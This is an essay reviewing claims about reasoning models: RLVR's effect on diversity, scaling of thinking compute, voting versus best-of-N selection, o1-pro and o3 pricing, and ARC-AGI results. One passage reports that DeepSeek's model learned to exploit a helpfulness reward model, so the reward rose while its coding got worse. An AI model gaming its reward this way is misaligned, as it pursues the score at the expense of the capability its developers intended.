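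Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave the most detailed reply in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the training on checkable answers discussed here). Suppose the model solves a problem once in eight attempts during training. Its chance of solving it within 256 tries is then 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is practically 1. More training on that problem can't improve the 256-try score, but it can narrow the range of approaches the model takes, so that it fails on other problems. The score could therefore fall even when the model has made real gains.

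Chen and colleagues looked for those gains in a model with 7 billion parameters. After ordinary training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, the 256-try score on difficult tests rose above the base model's. A more refined version of this method raised the score on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three of the test's 30 problems, but left it almost unchanged on three larger tests.

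It is also hard to show that a model could never have solved a problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has about a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that standard training cannot produce an answer to which the model originally gave zero probability. It adds that the importance of this limit depends on the model, the task and the length of training, and that findings often conflict because base models differ in how well they already suit the task.

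Evidence from inside the models is also mixed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in training and clearly present by the end, and interpreted them as signs of new behaviour. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed what models wrote but not how they internally represented errors in arithmetic. The studies examined different things, so both could be right.

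*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, shows how the question can affect spending. With 64 tries at each of 30 problems, the base model solved 20 and the trained model solved 19. The team therefore cancelled a longer training run, but acknowledged that a different recipe, with more steps and more varied tasks, might have done better.

On balance, most of the measured benefit at this scale is greater reliability, with a small amount of new ability. Greater reliability is still a large benefit, because someone who asks a question once has no use for a correct answer that turns up on the 200th try. The finding also fits de Gregorio's formula, "intuition-guided exploration", better than his harsher remarks about base models, which he says were trained "to parrot". If exploration mostly strengthens what the base model can already do, much of the result depends on the base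 model's intuition.

### Tasks that are hard to mark

De Gregorio thought the method was worked out only for tasks with checkable answers. He expected trouble with tasks where the reward is subjective, such as creative writing, and with long tasks, where many actions may be needed before anything can be verified.

This was a fair description of the state of the art. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), which proposes learning from demonstrations instead, also describes reinforcement learning of this kind as fundamentally limited to verifiable tasks. When DeepSeek used a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the language model got worse at competitive programming. The language model had learned to exploit the reward model, so DeepSeek limited preference rewards to the last 400 steps of R1's training. Subjective rewards were still usable in small amounts, and that final stage,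 which also included checkable problems, raised R1's AlpacaEval score by 25 points.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. This was about an hour in March 2025, when de Gregorio was writing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put it at up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too. These results count against his worry about long tasks. His worry about subjective tasks has held up better, because models may be improving on them by using skills learned on checkable problems, even if nobody has found a reliable reward for subjective ones.

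The range of problems whose answers can be checked has also changed. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because it was too hard to tell whether they were correct. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that a version followed a day later in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

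### Breadth, depth and a Pokémon player

The program that prompted de Gregorio's essay had about 10 million parameters and had finished a Pokémon game, which Anthropic's Claude had not managed. He estimates that it was 60,500 times smaller than DeepSeek-V3. It had learned that one game by reinforcement learning, and he uses it to contrast skill at a single task with breadth across many. He writes in TheWhiteBox that every superhuman AI so far had been trained for a single task, as AlphaGo was for Go. Reinforcement learning had yet to produce comparable results in general models because developers were still working out how to apply it to them.

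His use of AlphaZero confuses the argument, because he cites it both as a single-task system and as proof that skills learned in one game can transfer to another. DeepMind trained a separate network for each of AlphaZero's three games, so no skill passed between them.

The claim was a reasonable summary of the record in March 2025. The mathematical results of 2026 count against it as a lasting rule, though some are more relevant than others. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, but because the model was internal, it is harder to say how specialized it was. Two other results came from models built for general use. Anthropic's Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao judged it highly unlikely that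 brute force would have found the counterexample. In November, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They credited the main ideas to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

These models have gone beyond the best human work on particular problems without being built only for those problems. De Gregorio hoped that reinforcement learning on top of a language model would lead to something like this, and he took the little Pokémon player as a sign that it could. But the models are not superhuman in the way AlphaGo was, because they have solved some problems that defeated the experts but do not beat every expert every time.

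## What longer thinking buys and what it costs

De Gregorio's "inference scaling law" is that a model thinks better the longer it thinks, but it doesn't specify how much a given amount of extra thinking helps. OpenAI's chart of o1's AIME accuracy against thinking time doesn't show this either, because the company left the numbers off the compute axis.

### A hundred times the compute

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord says he thinks many people misread that chart. Logarithmic scales usually go on the vertical axis, where they make explosive growth look modest. OpenAI put one on the horizontal axis, so what looks like steady progress comes with rapidly rising costs.

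In October 2025, Ord estimated the amounts from the slopes of OpenAI's two lines. A hundredfold increase in compute for thinking raises accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while the same increase for reinforcement learning raises it only from about 33% to 66%. A longer curve from the o3 launch, on another version of the exam, fits the same pattern, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold.

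In the middle of the range, each tenfold increase in thinking adds about 30 percentage points, and each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds about 15.

| Gain in accuracy | Compute per answer | Reinforcement learning compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | × 2.2 | × 4.6 |
| 30 points | × 10 | × 100 |
| 60 points | × 100 | × 10,000 |

A line half as steep sounds like twice the cost. On a logarithmic axis, it means squaring the multiplier.

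Reinforcement learning was still good value at first, because a company pays for training once but pays for thinking with every answer. Ord supposes that for o1 it cost 1% as much as pre-training. Using ten times as much reinforcement learning would then raise the total training cost by only about 9%, while getting the same gain from longer thinking would take about three times as many tokens in every answer. This advantage ends once reinforcement learning costs as much as pre-training, because another tenfold increase then multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. A chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached this point by July 2025.

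The two kinds of compute also depend on each other. Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mostly by teaching a model to make good use of a much longer chain of thought, about 30 times longer in one of his examples. De Gregorio's law therefore needs the condition that the model has learned to use the extra length. Ord's exchange rate also has a limit. If training raises the level at which accuracy flattens out, no amount of extra thinking by the less trained model will make up the difference.

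A straight line on this kind of chart doesn't show that a model is thinking well, either. Ord compares o1 with *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), in which Brown, Juravsky and colleagues ran ordinary models up to thousands of times on each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. Their curves also look nearly straight between 20% and 80%. Ord guesses that o1 does better than this brute force, but Forethought published his essay with a warning that OpenAI's data give little evidence of this. A steeper line or a higher ceiling than repeated sampling can reach would be better evidence.

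### Where the gains level off

OpenAI's own figures include a case where accuracy rose much more slowly with compute. With one answer per problem, o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME. A majority vote among 64 answers raised this to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to pick from 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. The vote added 9 points for 64 times the compute, or about 5 points per tenfold increase instead of 30. The gain was smaller partly because a model already at 74% has less room to improve.

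On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult questions in physics, chemistry and biology, the vote barely raised o1's score, from 77.3% with single answers to 78.0% with 64. In biology, its score fell from 69.2% to 68.4%.

More thinking within a single answer can also be wasteful. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the answers on which o3 spent the most tokens were the most likely to be wrong. Harder puzzles take longer and also produce more mistakes, so this doesn't refute de Gregorio. A fairer test is to compare two settings on the same puzzle. ARC Prize found that o3's "high" setting consistently used more tokens than "medium" to reach the same answers, and recommended medium to anyone watching costs. But its chart highlights puzzles that both settings solved, where high could not have been more accurate.

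Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple found a more serious limit in the puzzle experiments they reported in *The Illusion of Thinking*. Beyond a certain complexity, the accuracy of the reasoning models they tested collapsed. The models wrote more as the puzzles got harder, but past a certain point they wrote less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Willison (2025), in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, saw the work as a more thorough version of the trick questions that people had long used to expose language models.

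The drop in effort limits the law's practical use, because the law only helps if the model thinks longer when it needs to. But these results describe the models of early 2025, and METR's later measurements show that models can now work productively for much longer.

### Best-of-N and majority vote

In March 2025, when OpenAI began selling developers access to o1-pro, a more expensive version of o1, De Gregorio reported in TheWhiteBox that it was "heavily rumored" to be a best-of-N model. Such a model generates several chains of thought and chooses the best, a technique he called majority sampling or self-consistency.

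These are two different techniques. Both start with several answers, but a majority vote returns the most common one, while best-of-N returns the one that a verifier scores highest. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model makes five independent tries, each with a 60% chance of being right. The vote succeeds if at least three tries are right:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 68%

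A perfect verifier needs only one right answer among the five:

1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99%

The gap is wider on a harder question. If each try has a 40% chance of being right, the vote succeeds only 32% of the time, which is worse than asking once, while the perfect verifier succeeds 92% of the time. A vote favors the model's most common answer even when that answer is wrong, which may be why voting over 64 answers improved o1's GPQA score so little. Real verifiers make mistakes, and several tries by one model are never fully independent.

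OpenAI had already shown that choosing well among a model's answers can matter a lot. It trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, with the same limit of 50 submissions per problem as the human contestants. The system wrote many more programs than that and chose which to submit by running them on the contest's public test cases and on tests the model had written, and by using a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, while choosing at random would have averaged 156. When the model was allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal. It used no selection strategy in that case, because the contest's grader checked the programs instead.

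It matters which method the rumour referred to, because a vote would have made o1-pro more consistent on questions that o1 usually got right. A good verifier could also have picked out correct answers to questions that o1 usually got wrong.

### The price of an answer

De Gregorio was mainly angry about the price of o1-pro, for which OpenAI charged $150 per million input tokens and $600 per million output tokens. He told readers of TheWhiteBox to fire any technology chief who suggested paying that, and recommended the $200 subscription to anyone who really needed the model.

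He estimated that reasoning models use about twenty times as many tokens as ordinary ones. If an ordinary model answers a question in 500 tokens, a reasoning model would then need 10,000, which cost $6 at o1-pro's price, so $200 would buy about 33 answers. A 500-token answer from GPT-4o mini, which he puts at exactly a thousandth of the price per token, costs $0.0003. The o1-pro answer is therefore 20,000 times as expensive, which is a much stronger complaint than the factor of 1,000 he gives.

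He also explains why output costs more than input. A model can read all the tokens of a question at once, so the chip uses each part of the network it fetches from memory on many tokens. The model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the network again for each one, so it spends more of its time moving data. The explanation is sound, but he was wrong to find it unusual that output cost four times as much as input. GPT-4o and o3 had the same ratio, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had a ratio of five.

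Willison (2025) reported that on 10 June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80%, from $40 to $8 per million output tokens. OpenAI said the model was the same, and an employee credited engineers who had made it more efficient to run. OpenAI released o3-pro at about the same time, and ARC Prize lists its price as $80 per million output tokens.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Cost of a 10,000-token answer |
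|---|---|---|
| o1-pro, March 2025 | $600 | $6.00 |
| o3-pro | $80 | $0.80 |
| o3, before the cut | $40 | $0.40 |
| o3, after the cut | $8 | $0.08 |

o3 was now slightly cheaper per token than GPT-4o, at $10. The extra cost of reasoning came entirely from its length: a 500-token answer from GPT-4o cost half a cent, and a 10,000-token answer from o3 cost 8 cents. De Gregorio's complaint about the price per token was out of date within three months, but his point about the number of tokens still applied.

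### "Basically human-level"

In his o1 essay for TheWhiteBox, de Gregorio calls the new models "basically human-level" in mathematics, code and PhD-level science, but says they are not generally as good as people with PhDs. OpenAI made the same distinction. On the GPQA questions, o1 outscored experts with PhDs whom the company had recruited, but OpenAI cautioned that this showed only that the model was better at some problems that someone with a PhD should be able to solve.

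The science results are also uneven. With a single answer per question, o1 scored 92.8% in physics but 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. It beat GPT-4o by 33 points in physics but by fewer than 8 in biology.

OpenAI's o1 solved about 11 of the AIME's 15 problems when it gave one answer to each, so "human-level" almost understates its ability in mathematics. But OpenAI's claim that o1 would place among the country's top 500 students rests on a score of 13.9, which the model reached only by choosing from 1,000 answers to each problem.

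De Gregorio reports the headline coding figure correctly. A version of o1 with further training on programming contests reached the 93rd percentile on Codeforces, a competitive programming site. The other OpenAI figures put this in context:

| Model | Codeforces percentile |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11th |
| o1-preview | 62nd |
| o1 | 89th |
| o1 with further programming training | 93rd |

At the time, De Gregorio's readers could use only o1-preview and o1-mini, not the model that reached the 93rd percentile. He also wrongly described the people that model beat as "the best of the best", since outscoring 93% of a site's users doesn't mean outscoring its elite. The specially trained model placed in the 49th percentile at the informatics olympiad, where the field is far stronger.

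When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, the launch charts that Willison recorded showed it scoring 96.7% on the AIME, against 83.3% for o1, and 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, against 78.0%. The charts' figures for o1 and o1-preview match the majority-vote scores that OpenAI had published in September, so o3's scores may also come from votes among many answers. Its Codeforces rating of 2727 certainly came from a vote, and Interconnects noted that OpenAI did not disclose the number of answers. *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress* puts that rating at 175th among about 168,000 recent users. Comparing o3 with a person requires deciding whether the person may also try each problem dozens of times.

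### o3 and the ARC puzzles

De Gregorio wrote an essay on o3 when it was announced. TheWhiteBox lists it at an address ending in "is-openai-o3-really-agi" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). The address doesn't show how he answered that question.

The question arose mainly because of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. GPT-4o scored 5%, while the preview of o3 scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. Still, Chollet wrote for ARC Prize that he did not think o3 was AGI, because it failed at some very easy tasks.

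The larger setting used 172 times the compute and scored about 12 points higher. That is roughly 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, about the same as the gain from voting on the AIME. In both cases, the model was already about three-quarters right before the increase.

Nobody outside OpenAI knew what the larger setting cost. *OpenAI's o3 costs way, way more than you think* (Gülen, 2025) reported that ARC Prize first estimated about $3,000 per puzzle, then raised the figure to nearly $30,000. ARC Prize based the higher estimate on o1-pro's price of $600 per million tokens. It has since switched to o3-pro's price, which lowers the estimate to $4,560. The smaller setting costs $26 per puzzle, while a person charges about $5.

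Ord argued that these results were weak evidence of progress from o1 to o3. Even the smaller setting used more than ten times the compute of o1's cheapest run, and nobody had published results for both models at the same cost. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. Working from the $3,000 estimate, Ord expected costs to fall fourfold a year, so the larger setting would take about five years to become a thousand times cheaper. Less than five months later, OpenAI cut o3's price fivefold, although a list price is only a rough guide to cost.

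The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. OpenAI had adapted it for chat, gave it less compute per answer and had not trained it directly on the puzzles. ARC Prize tested it on the original benchmark and on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor.

| Model | Setting | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview | 6 samples | 75.7% | – |
| o3 preview | 1,024 samples | 87.5% | – |
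| Released o3 | Low | 41% | 1.9% |
| Released o3 | Medium | 53% | 2.9% |

At the high setting, the released model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 original puzzles, so ARC Prize did not give it an official score.

The drop from the preview to the released model shows how much the December result depended on its special conditions, though not which of them mattered most. Still, o1 had reached at most 32% on the original puzzles, so the released model kept a good part of the improvement without the direct training or the enormous budget. ARC-AGI-2 also shows the limits of the scaling law. Moving from the low to the medium setting raised the cost per puzzle from $1.22 to $2.52, but o3 solved only about one more puzzle in every hundred.

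These scores support de Gregorio's refusal in 2024 to treat exam results as evidence of general ability, because a model that beat PhD holders on science questions could still fail at puzzles that ordinary people can solve. The scores are much less useful as a guide to models in late 2026, which have solved research problems that specialists had been unable to solve for decades.
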